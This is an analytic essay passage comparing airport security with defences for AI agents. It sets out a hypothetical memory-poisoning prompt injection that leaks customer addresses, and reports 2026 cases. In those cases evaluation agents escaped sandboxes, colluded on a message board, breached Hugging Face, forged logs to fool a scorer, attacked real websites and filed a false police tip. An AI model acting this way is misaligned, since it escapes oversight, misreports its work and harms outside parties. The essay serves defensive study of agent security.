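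A small leak can also do great harm. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that if the sender and receiver can both act strategically, they can use whatever capacity remains to pass the most damaging fact available. A single bit could reveal whether someone is likely to default on a loan, or tell a violent former partner whether a woman still lives at the address on her account. The argument is theoretical, with no experiment behind it, and it matters less where the harm would require many separate facts, as with a stolen customer list. But it means the shop should decide which questions an outsider may ask, as well as how many.

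Another way to relax noninterference is to allow interference only through a channel that a person monitors. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent's memory, the notes it keeps between sessions. The agent's main model receives only meaningless labels in place of untrusted memories, much like the hidden variables in FIDES. Before the content behind a label can be used, someone has to approve the exact text on a screen. The paper proves that if the screen shows the same things in two runs and the person makes the same decisions, the agent behaves the same way in both, however much the hidden memories differ. A computer has checked the core of the proof.

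The proof covers the opening but not the judgement of the reviewer, who can be a person or another model. Once the reviewer approves a piece of text for use with a tool, the agent can use that text with that tool again without asking. Jiang and colleagues observed no successful attacks when they tested the design with simple automatic reviewers. The design would be harder to use at a support desk, where nearly everything the agent works with comes from strangers and a reviewer would have to approve a large share of it.

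### Where data are easier than passengers

In other respects data are easier to control. San Diego's officers lost sight of one man and had to treat thousands of people as suspect. A shop can log every crossing, so it can look up which emails the agent read on Tuesday, which records it opened afterwards and where it sent its replies. This works only if software outside the agent's control keeps the log. The log can show that the agent read a sentence before it acted, but not always that the sentence caused the action.

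The shop can also reduce an email to data in a fixed format, such as an order number, and let only that through, whereas an airport must admit or refuse the whole passenger.

The greatest advantage is the snapshot, a saved copy of an entire environment. Restoring a snapshot, like rebuilding a sandbox, removes something harmful without anyone having to find it.

Memory is harder to restore this way, because each day's notes include things the shop wants to keep. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memories, reports a test of seven recovery procedures. The testers planted 30 false entries in a memory and scored each procedure on how many it removed, how much useful material survived, and whether the false entries came back. Doing nothing scored zero, and so did erasing everything. Deleting all entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Software that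 looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, because the planted entries read like ordinary facts. The test used only one kind of store and favours a feature of memorywire's own format, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.036 is very large.

Even careful attempts to remove false memories from an agent can go wrong. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 310 poisoning cases on each of 24 combinations of agent, memory and model. In about half of the tests, the false memory led to the harmful result the attacker wanted. Repairs often removed good memories along with the false one. The share of repairs that removed the false memory was 30.2 percentage points higher than the share that also kept the memories the agent needed.

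### The data behind the doors

Airports use data to decide which people may pass, so the contrast between passengers and data isn't sharp. A guard can see a worker's face, but the worker's right to enter is stored in a record. The European Commission requires airports to have a system that detects attempts to use a lost or stolen card. A card reader with an outdated list would miss the attempt and open the door. Records also matter for supplies. Under the Commission's 2026 rules, a regulated supplier, a firm trusted to screen goods for airport shops, doesn't count as approved until its details are in a Union database.

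In August 2024, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry disclosed a flaw in a website that some small American airlines used to confirm who their crew were. Confirmed crew could skip passenger screening. The flaw would have let an outsider add an invented employee to an airline's list, and the airport's walls, scanners and guards would not have detected the false entry. The TSA replied that it did not rely on that database alone to verify crew members, so it is uncertain how far the invented employee would have got.

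Conservation still applied to the people in this case, since an impostor would have had to walk in like anybody else. It did not apply to the permission, because someone could create that with a line of text, so an airport that protects its doors but neglects its lists has the shop's problem as well as its own.

### A contaminated email in the agent's memory

Suppose the shop gives its support agent a memory, shared across all its cases, so that it can learn how the staff handle unusual claims. The shop hasn't yet restricted where replies can go. The following incident is invented, but researchers have produced its main parts in tests.

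On Monday morning, an email arrives containing a prompt injection. The agent answers the email normally but also saves a note that copies of all courier claims must go to an outside address. Nothing else happens that day. On Thursday morning, a staff member notices the address on a reply and asks the engineer what it is.

The delay is realistic. In *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), an email enters an agent's memory without any visible sign and takes effect in a later session, when the user discusses something sensitive. *MemoryDojo* (2026) traced an emailed instruction that the agent had stored in its first session and found that the memory was still supplying it just before the twentieth. Starting a new session for each customer, as the shop does, gives little protection here because the memory carries the note from one session to the next.

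The engineer first stops the agent and revokes its credentials. This takes a minute or two, whereas emptying a terminal takes hours. Credentials tied to a single case will already have expired.

Next she has to find everything the note has reached. The agent has handled 300 cases since Monday. The log shows that the memory supplied the note in 40 of them, and that the agent sent a customer's details to the outside address in 12. She has to check what the memory supplied, not only what the agent searched for. In another example from *MemoryDojo*, the search returned only harmless facts, but one of them was linked to the poisoned entry, and the memory added that entry automatically.

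Deleting the note is not enough either. The memory system summarized the week's lessons on Wednesday night, and the summary repeats the instruction in different words. Unlike a passenger who leaves a terminal, a deleted note can leave its content behind. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that contamination can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies, and reappear after an apparent clean-up.

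She could restore Sunday night's snapshot of the memory, taken before the email arrived. That would remove the note and the summary, but also three days of useful notes. She restores it and then adds back the notes that staff wrote themselves. If the email had arrived a month ago and the shop kept snapshots for only two weeks, every snapshot would contain the note, and she would have to purge the memory by source.

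| What the email reached | What the engineer does | What she may not be able to undo |
|---|---|---|
| The note, the summary and the index | Restores Sunday's snapshot | Copies that staff pasted into their own files |
| Useful notes from the same three days | Adds back those from trusted sources | The loss of the rest |
| The agent's credentials | Revokes them and issues new ones | Whatever the agent did with the old ones |
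| Refunds in the 40 cases | Checks each one against the order records | Payments that the bank won't reverse |
| Changes to the live website since Monday | Restores the last version that the website team approved | Orders that customers lost in the meantime |
| Twelve customers' names and addresses | Tells the customers | The stranger's copies |

The shop does better than San Diego in every row before the last. Its log narrows 300 suspect cases to 40, while the airport had to clear everyone because it had no record of whom the man had met. She can search the memory and restore the website in an afternoon, and most of the desk's other work can continue.

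One email affected 40 cases because all the cases shared one memory. Like Love Field, that memory is a single zone behind a single check. If each customer's case had a separate memory, the note would have stayed in the sender's. The agent would then have to learn about unusual claims some other way, perhaps from a page of guidance that the staff write and the agent can't edit. That seems a small drawback for a desk with a hundred cases a day.

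Nothing in the table can retrieve the 12 addresses. The shop could have prevented the leak with a rule that replies go only to the address on the order, but by Thursday that rule can protect only future customers. If the stranger had taken passwords, the 12 customers could have changed them within minutes, but they can't easily change where they live.

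## How much harm comes from those already allowed in?

The agent that sent those 12 addresses to a stranger was acting on an outsider's idea, but it was an insider because the shop had already given it access to the mailbox and the customer records.

If insiders cause most of the serious harm, much of the effort at the outer crossing is misplaced. That would count against the classic checkpoint, where scrutiny mostly ends once somebody is in, and in favour of zero trust, where checks continue. It would also support the view that organisations make the boundary, since whether anyone notices a colleague misbehaving depends a lot on staffing and habit. The answer matters less to supporters of information-flow control, because a label can block a leak whoever causes it. Engineers who separate what changes from what stays care mostly about the narrower question of whether a newly installed part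 deserves the access of the part it replaced.

### Three airport cases

In December 2014, prosecutors in New York announced gun-smuggling charges, saying that a baggage handler at Atlanta's airport had helped a former airline employee get more than a hundred firearms onto passenger flights over several months. The guns were for sale, and nobody fired one on an aircraft.

On 31 October 2015, a Russian airliner broke up over the Sinai peninsula after leaving Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, killing all 224 people on board. Russian investigators concluded that a bomb had destroyed it. News reports later named an airline mechanic as a suspect, but Egyptian officials denied this, and no court is known to have convicted an airport worker. In the third case, in February 2016, a bomb tore a hole in a Daallo Airlines aircraft shortly after it left Mogadishu. The blast killed the man who had carried the bomb,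 and the crew landed safely. That May, a Somali military court convicted ten people, including a former security official at the airport.

An insider's role is proven in the Mogadishu case but only suspected in the Egyptian one. Together the cases make it plausible that one worker can defeat a working passenger checkpoint and do as much harm as any passenger acting alone. They don't show what share of the danger comes from insiders, because this list includes only cases where insider involvement was proven or suspected. The hijackers who led the United States to adopt universal screening in 1973 were passengers, as was the man who tried to blow up the Detroit flight in 2009.

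### Who should screen the staff

In Europe, guards screen every worker who enters a critical part of an airport, but the United States has relied more on vetting. American workers with unescorted access can usually enter secured areas without physical screening, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (Srinivasan, 2025). The TSA thought that vetting had generally worked but wasn't enough.

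In October 2020 the TSA proposed that the country's largest airports randomly search workers, and whatever they carry, as they enter certain secured areas. It also wanted the airports to buy equipment for detecting explosives. About 170 airport operators commented, as did trade groups, and nearly all had concerns. Many thought the TSA should do the searching itself. The TSA replied that security was a "shared responsibility" and finished the rule in April 2023 with few changes. The rule took effect that September.

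Several cities that run airports and the airports' trade association challenged the rule in court. They argued, among other things, that Congress had given the job of screening workers to the TSA. On 22 August 2025 the court ruled for them without deciding who should do the screening, because the TSA had consulted airport operators but not the public, and the law required it to consult both. Srinivasan pointed out that the workers who would be searched might have had useful comments. The judges struck down the rule but, worried about what might happen without it, left it in force until the TSA either properly adopts a new one or decides that it doesn't need one.

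Random searches also work better against insiders who smuggle repeatedly than against those who do it once. If guards search one worker in ten, a smuggler who brings something in on 20 separate days has an 88 per cent chance of being searched at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), so the searches would probably disrupt a scheme like the one in Atlanta. Someone who needs to bring in a bomb only once has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a search. The European rule for critical parts is much stronger against that person, though a search still has to find the bomb. A program can check every request as easily as one in ten, so the shop would need to sample only where a person does the checking.

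### Agents that left their evaluation

The best-documented insider case in AI took place at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. Each agent had its own sandbox, where it could run code and install software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network. It wasn't supposed to reach the internet or communicate with other agents. OpenAI had left off some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have, to measure the models' full capabilities.

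The boundary failed at the package store, which every agent needed and which had internet access so that it could download packages. The agents used the store to exchange messages and then to reach the internet. OpenAI found that between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

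OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission and left each other messages | An internal team noticed, but the leaders who handled the July response did not know how much it mattered |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
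| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package store until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, took it offline and rebuilt it; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Got out again and started a new message board | None recorded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took over an OpenAI cluster | Another alert led OpenAI to stop the evaluation and, the next day, to connect it with Hugging Face |

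Understanding what was going on therefore took about eight weeks from the first unauthorised internet access, and nine days from the first intrusion at Hugging Face. The detectors worked reasonably well. Staff had an alert two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, and they had traced it to the right evaluation. But no one both understood the alert and was expected to stop the run, which is good evidence for the view that organisations make the boundary.

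OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists the changes the company has made, including more isolated sandboxes and tighter network controls. Whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of their chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. After a severe alert, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also removed the package store from that research environment.

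The monitors existed in July but weren't running on this evaluation. OpenAI believes its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be a little generous, because the company improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for.

### Why the agents joined in

Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, went to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of those involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

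No outsider told the agents to do this. ExploitGym's developers didn't intend it, but perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They worked out the answers within hours, then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

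This incident is a problem for anyone who puts most of their effort into screening what comes in. A perfect detector of hostile text at the entrance to the sandbox would have found nothing, because the trouble began with an ordinary task that happened to be impossible. Supporters of a firm boundary can fairly answer that a sandbox is meant to keep things in, and that this one leaked because it shared a service with all the others. Both points seem right, so the incident is evidence against relying only on screening but not against having a firm boundary.

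### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Anthropic had two sets of incidents of its own. In the first, three models were taking part in exercises run with an outside firm, Irregular. Each model was told to break into a fictional machine in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access, and they attacked real systems that they treated as part of the exercise.

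Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that the earliest incident was in April, and that Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and identified all three cases the next day. Finding the evidence took about a day, though it had been in the records for up to three months.

The second set came to light on 9 October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up tip from a supposed witness.

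No technical barrier stopped the model from submitting the false tip. The boundary was a list of instructions, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) takes from the company's own account. The list told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it "did not rule out form submissions". The only check that worked was the spam filter on the police site, which caught the tip before it reached a detective, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The police objected that they didn't hear about it for two months.

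Other Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new classifier that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. If it detects an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent evaluations of unreleased models. Where its own sandbox tools were in use, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems, but it did find misconfigured sandboxes and models that had made use of the wrong settings.

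Wrong settings and incomplete instructions account for most of what went wrong at Anthropic. A small organization is much more likely to have that kind of problem than the kind OpenAI had, in which an agent discovered an unknown flaw.

### In through a supplier

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents got in through third-party software, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Although Cathedral was an outsider, the software counts as an insider because Anthropic had given it legitimate access.

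Cathedral says its agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems, and Anthropic has confirmed limited access, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports that the exposed data included meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and internal messages. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral contacted it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also said nobody had reached its source code, its customers' conversations with Claude or the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

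On Anthropic's account, separating the zones seems to have worked, because the intruders reached office systems but not the model weights. A record of failed attempts on the weights would be more persuasive. Researchers who want to prove a point have little reason to continue once they can see salary records, so the boundary may have held only because nobody tested it. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's statement that its agents did not affect customer data, since the agents were trying to find out how a scoring program worked and had no use for that data.

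OpenAI's case also shows that separation can fail when zones share a component. More than a thousand sandboxes shared one package store, so they were effectively a single zone to anything that could take over the store. Anthropic's weights were presumably safer because the sales software had no route to them, rather than because either zone was better defended. The separation still did not protect the employees whose pay information was in the exposed zone.

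### Where an agent differs from an employee

Nadella's advice to treat models as possible insiders fits these cases well, but an agent differs from a human employee. An airport worker who wants accomplices has to approach colleagues one at a time, and any of them may report her, so large conspiracies among people tend to fail. If each colleague has a 5 per cent chance of reporting her, the chance that nobody does is 36 per cent after 20 approaches (0.95²⁰) and practically zero after 700.

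Copies of one model don't give the same protection, because whatever persuades one will probably persuade most of the others. Wijk and colleagues found that of 533 agents already on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined it, even though they recognised that it was outside their task and unethical. Agents also found the board quickly, with more than 50 of them sending over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first.

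OpenAI quotes some agents that called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. But every alarm in the company's account came from its staff or its monitoring software. The agents don't seem to have worked under anything like the American airport worker's duty to challenge anyone without a badge. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, which covers only part of that duty.

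In other ways an agent is much easier to supervise than an airport worker. Its operator can cut it off mid-task, whereas an airport that cancels a worker's badge still has to find the worker. The operator can also record everything the agent reads and does, and often its reasoning, while no airport has such a complete record of a baggage handler's shift.

Both advantages were smaller in practice. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation on 19 July but did not halt all training and use of the main model until 25 July, and staff found another copy of a related model running on 29 July. Stopping an agent also doesn't remove what it has left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in the package store.

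Wijk and colleagues had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or some 36 working years, to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

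In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the agents had made the log show false results for some of their commands. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but acknowledged that better forgeries would have been harder to see. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. That makes their motives less worrying, but people reading the forged logs would be misled just the same.

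OpenAI chose the inquiry's dates, agreed on its questions, and could remove non-public information from the text. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that such an inquiry should not be called independent. The investigators took no payment, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The numbers are probably sound for the week they cover. It is harder to tell whether that week was typical, because the earlier and later break-ins were outside the agreed scope.

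### The shop's hundred sessions

The online shop's one support agent starts a new session for each customer, so on an ordinary day the shop runs about a hundred copies. They aren't meant to communicate, but they can all read the error logs, and any place where one session can write and another can read could carry messages between them. The engineer should list those places along with the tools and treat each one as a crossing. In this shop, they are the logs, the shared memory if it still exists, and the notes field on a customer's order.

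She should also make sure that the agent can report when it can't complete a task. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not complete. A support agent told to resolve every complaint, with no way to pass one on, is in a similar but milder position. The shop could add a button that hands the case to a person, who would then spend a few minutes on it.

The shop also has to decide who may stop the agent. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would suit the shop, but a stricter rule would also work, such as stopping the agent at once and investigating afterwards. If a false alarm shuts the desk for two hours once a month, about 25 customers wait a little longer for a reply. Stopping the agent at once would be a problem on a night when the checkout page is down, because it would also stop the repair.

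## Does the boundary hold under daily pressure?

A rule to stop the support agent after every severe alert is easy to write when nothing is going wrong. After the third false alarm in a week, or when the checkout page is down and customers are complaining, somebody will want to suspend it for one night. If nobody objects, the suspension may become permanent.

The five views differ on how queues, costs and exemptions affect a sound design. The firm boundary is the most vulnerable, because everyone in a hurry has to use the same few openings. Under zero trust, software does most of the checks, so fatigue isn't a problem, but people still grant exceptions. Information-flow control comes under pressure whenever a label blocks honest work and someone relabels the data to get it through. Engineers who separate what changes from what stays can at least move a check without rebuilding everything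 around it. Scholars who think organisations make the boundary would expect all of this, since they think everyday compromises produced it.

### Counting the seconds

In *Security by Design* (2020), Maguire, an anthropologist, and Westbrook, a law professor, describe how these compromises look to the officials who make them. They have studied European counterterrorism officials since 2015. An airport police officer told them, "We don't make money, we cost money." They report that airports weigh the risk and cost of each new measure against the delay to passengers, which airports count to the second.

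A few extra seconds per passenger matter at a busy checkpoint because it has little spare capacity. Suppose a lane spends 24 seconds on each passenger, so it can handle 150 an hour, and 150 arrive each hour. A new five-second check cuts the lane's capacity to 124 an hour. The queue then grows by 26 people an hour, and after two hours the last person in it waits about 25 minutes. The manager can pay for another lane, or the staff can look at each bag a little less carefully, and nobody measures how that affects security.

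Faster checks don't always save time. A partner in a technology firm told Maguire about a trial of fast lanes for "trusted travellers", business-class passengers who paid for the status and submitted to biometric checks. Many signed up, and they got through security so quickly that they had to wait for their luggage or got stuck at the next bottleneck with the economy-class passengers.

### The crowd in front of the checkpoint

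On 22 March 2016, two bombs exploded in the check-in area of Brussels airport, and about an hour later a third exploded at a metro station. Thirty-five people died. That June, an attack on Istanbul's Atatürk airport killed more than 40. Both airport attacks struck crowds on landside, before the main checkpoint. Maguire and Westbrook describe the officials' nightmare as an attack that kills many people and leaves the airport's security system untouched.

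The checkpoint helps create that crowd because people have to wait in front of it. After Brussels, some security experts recommended the "Israeli model", which moves checks to the outskirts of the airport. But passengers would then queue there instead, and outer checks wouldn't stop an attacker on the staff. Atatürk already screened people at the terminal entrance. By the time a European counterterrorism research group met near Dublin in 2018, officials had rejected the Israeli model as excessive. They had also decided blast-resistant materials would cost too much and probably wouldn't reduce the risk.

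The online shop has a milder version of this problem. Someone who sends its support desk 10,000 emails in an hour can keep real customers from getting an answer, even if no harmful instruction gets past a check. A slower, more careful filter on the mailbox would make such an attack easier.

It was also unclear who should protect landside. A company may own the terminal while state police and private guards patrol it, and it is hard to say whether landside ends at the taxi stand or in the city centre. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, amended its standards to require governments to identify landside areas and specify who is responsible for them. At the closed training events that Maguire and Westbrook attended, "Who is responsible?" was still the main question. One officer, driving around the edge of a large airport, pointed at a distant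 terminal and said, "I can't protect this. How could I?"

These accounts come from a few officials whom the researchers got to know well, so they can't show how every airport decides. But they describe meetings that outsiders don't normally attend.

### Bending rules and changing them

Pressure affects individual workers too. The sociologist Alan Kirschenbaum and his colleagues, who observed and surveyed staff at European airports in the early 2010s, found that employees sometimes bent or broke security rules when a situation seemed to call for it. Employees often decided with coworkers what to do instead of following the written procedure. Some of this is useful, since no rulebook can cover every item in every bag. But a manager who never hears about the exceptions can't tell the sensible ones from those that could let a weapon through.

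Airports can also relax a rule openly. The TSA's PreCheck lanes have long let passengers who pay a fee and pass a background check keep their shoes on, and in July 2025 the United States extended this to everyone. The European Union restored the 100-millilitre limit on liquids at airports that had relaxed it for newer scanners, but less than a year later, also in July 2025, it approved a scanner that can check bottles of up to two litres. Heathrow airport in Britain dropped the limit in January 2026.

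PreCheck replaces part of the search with vetting, and the new scanners replace a crude limit on bottle size with an inspection of the bottle's contents. The new shoe policy also relies on scanners to replace the old check, but government investigators have questioned whether they can do so. Before dropping a check, an operator should test its replacement on whatever the old check was meant to catch, and should be able to restore the old check quickly if the replacement falls short. The European Union, for example, gave airports about a month's notice when it restored the limit on liquids.

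The shop might set up its own trusted lane by automatically paying small refunds to people who have been customers for at least five years. Anyone who took over a long-standing customer's account could then use the lane too.

### Approving without reading

Operators of AI agents often have a person approve actions that cross a security boundary. Claude Code, for example, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97 per cent by August 2026.

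A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the commands they approve. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of all commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than commands. But a user may also reject a safe plan because she would rather do the work another way.

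An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. During a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

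The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Each saw only one dangerous command, and people tend to miss rare targets, which may explain part of the result. Anthropic was also announcing that auto mode would become the default. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed.

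Auto mode also makes mistakes. In an earlier test, it missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves.

Another remedy is to prompt users less often by letting commands run inside a sandbox without asking for approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in internal use.

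Users who get too many permission prompts tend to make exemptions for themselves. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Sandboxing also removes prompts, but it still limits what commands can do.

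### Four hundred requests or twenty

Suppose the support agent handles a hundred cases a day and makes four requests in each, such as looking up an order or sending a reply. The shop could have an employee approve all 400 requests, or only the 20 that could do the most damage, such as large refunds, replies with attachments and new website code.

If she spends 15 seconds on each of the 400, the work takes an hour and 40 minutes. Spending three minutes on each of the 20 takes an hour. Spending three minutes on each of the 400 would take 20 hours.

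Suppose that ten harmful requests come up in a year, eight of them among the high-value requests. If she does as well as Anthropic's testers, she catches 17 per cent of the harmful requests among the day's first 50 and 5 per cent of those among the other 350, an average of 6.5 per cent across all 400.

| | All 400 requests | Only the 20 high-value requests |
|---|---|---|
| Time per request | 15 seconds | 3 minutes |
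| Staff time per day | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1 hour |
| Harmful requests she sees in a year | 10 | 8 |
| Share she catches | 6.5% | 17% |
| Harmful requests she catches in a year | 0.65 | 1.4 |

Both results are poor, but the second is probably too low, because three minutes gives her time to look up the order and compare it with the request. If that lets her catch half of the eight harmful requests on the shorter list each year, she stops four. The shorter list is better if she catches more than about 8 per cent of them (0.65 ÷ 8).

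In return, the shop accepts that two harmful requests a year will go through unreviewed. This is tolerable only if software already limits the other 380 requests, for instance by showing the agent one customer's orders and sending replies only to the address on the order. The list should also be based on possible damage rather than price, because a €30 refund can lose the shop €30, while an attachment might contain the whole customer list.

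An automatic reviewer could check the 380 daily requests as well. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent on its own staff's coding work. At that rate, the reviewer would wrongly stop one or two requests a day, though the rate may be different for customer service.

The shorter list is also more likely to last. An employee facing 400 prompts a day will probably start approving them in batches within a week. Twenty a day is manageable until December, when somebody may suggest halving the list by raising the refund limit. That may be sensible for a month, provided the shop gives the change an owner and an expiry date, as Google did with its exceptions.

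### Exemptions that join two zones

Some exemptions do more than let a few risky things through. Docker's agent sandboxes can't communicate directly over the network, but they can share a store of skills on the user's computer, because developers want their agents to reuse these instructions and scripts. By default, a sandbox can read the store but not change it.

A user may, however, allow one sandbox to write to the store. An agent there can then change a script that an agent in another sandbox later runs. Docker warns that this puts the sandboxes "in the same trust boundary". If ten sandboxes share the store and one can write to it, that one can contaminate the other nine. Anyone who inspects one of the nine will see read-only access and may conclude that the sandbox is safe. OpenAI's package store connected its sandboxes in a similar way.

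The shop could weaken the boundary between its agents by accident. Suppose the staff keep reply templates and coding guidelines in one shared folder. Someone lets the correspondence agent edit the folder so it can correct the templates, which saves ten minutes a week. The repair agent reads its guidelines from the same folder, so text from a stranger's email can now reach the agent that writes code for the website.

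Such shortcuts usually cause no trouble for a long time, and people come to see them as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how organisations relax their safety standards, get away with it, and build the lower standard into their culture. Accounts of the Challenger shuttle disaster partly blame this. In an essay discussed in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are similarly getting used to relying on the output of models that remain unpredictable and open to manipulation. Willison had been worrying that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a spectacular loss.

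A long run without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to assume. After *n* days without an incident, the shop can be 95 per cent confident only that the daily chance of one is below about 3/*n*. After 300 days, that limit is 1 per cent, which would still allow three or four incidents a year. This assumes that the agent, its tools and its attackers all stay the same.

Anthropic may be an example. In May 2026, it wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access was now routine. It argued that better training and safeguards had made failures less likely and that holding back now had greater downsides, though it acknowledged that the possible damage keeps growing. The company noticed the change and gave its reasons, so the case differs somewhat from what Vaughan described. Its defence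 would be stronger if it also said what evidence would lead it to withdraw the access.

### Who answers for an AI zone

When an exemption goes wrong at the shop, at least four parties can blame one another. The division of responsibility below is an inference from what each party controls.

| Party | What it decides | What it can't easily see or change |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | How it trains the model, and whether it announces changes | Which tools the shop connects |
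| The shop | The tools, limits and approvals | Why the model made a particular choice |
| The tool's supplier | Default permissions and updates | What else the agent can access |
| The employee who approves requests | Yes or no, one request at a time | Most of what the agent read beforehand |

The case for holding the shop responsible is strongest, because it alone chose to combine the mailbox, customer records and deployment tool. The shop may be able to recover some of its losses from the developer or the supplier. Blaming the employee would be unfair if the shop had asked her to approve 400 requests a day, since the shop could have known that she would miss most of the harmful ones.

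The developer's responsibility is harder to settle, especially for a model that is still in testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who notes that under European Union product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether, with AI, it is enough for a company to say it didn't want something to happen, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it.

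### The dispute over testing

An exemption in the EU AI Act could excuse developers altogether. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The agents that broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026 were being tested at the time.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that the European Commission's AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a disagreement, first reported by Euronews, about whether the EU AI Act applies when a model escapes from testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly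 doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that nobody drafting it had foreseen agents escaping from tests. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The Commission's second argument, which it gave to Soares, is that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with its first large training run. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written before the incidents, confirms that the Act and its code of practice impose duties during development, but treats the question of which models the Act covers separately. In his reading, the Act covers a model that a company uses internally unless its only purpose is scientific research, but probably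 doesn't cover testing before internal use. Most of OpenAI's agents ran on an internal research model, so the Commission's argument may fit them poorly.

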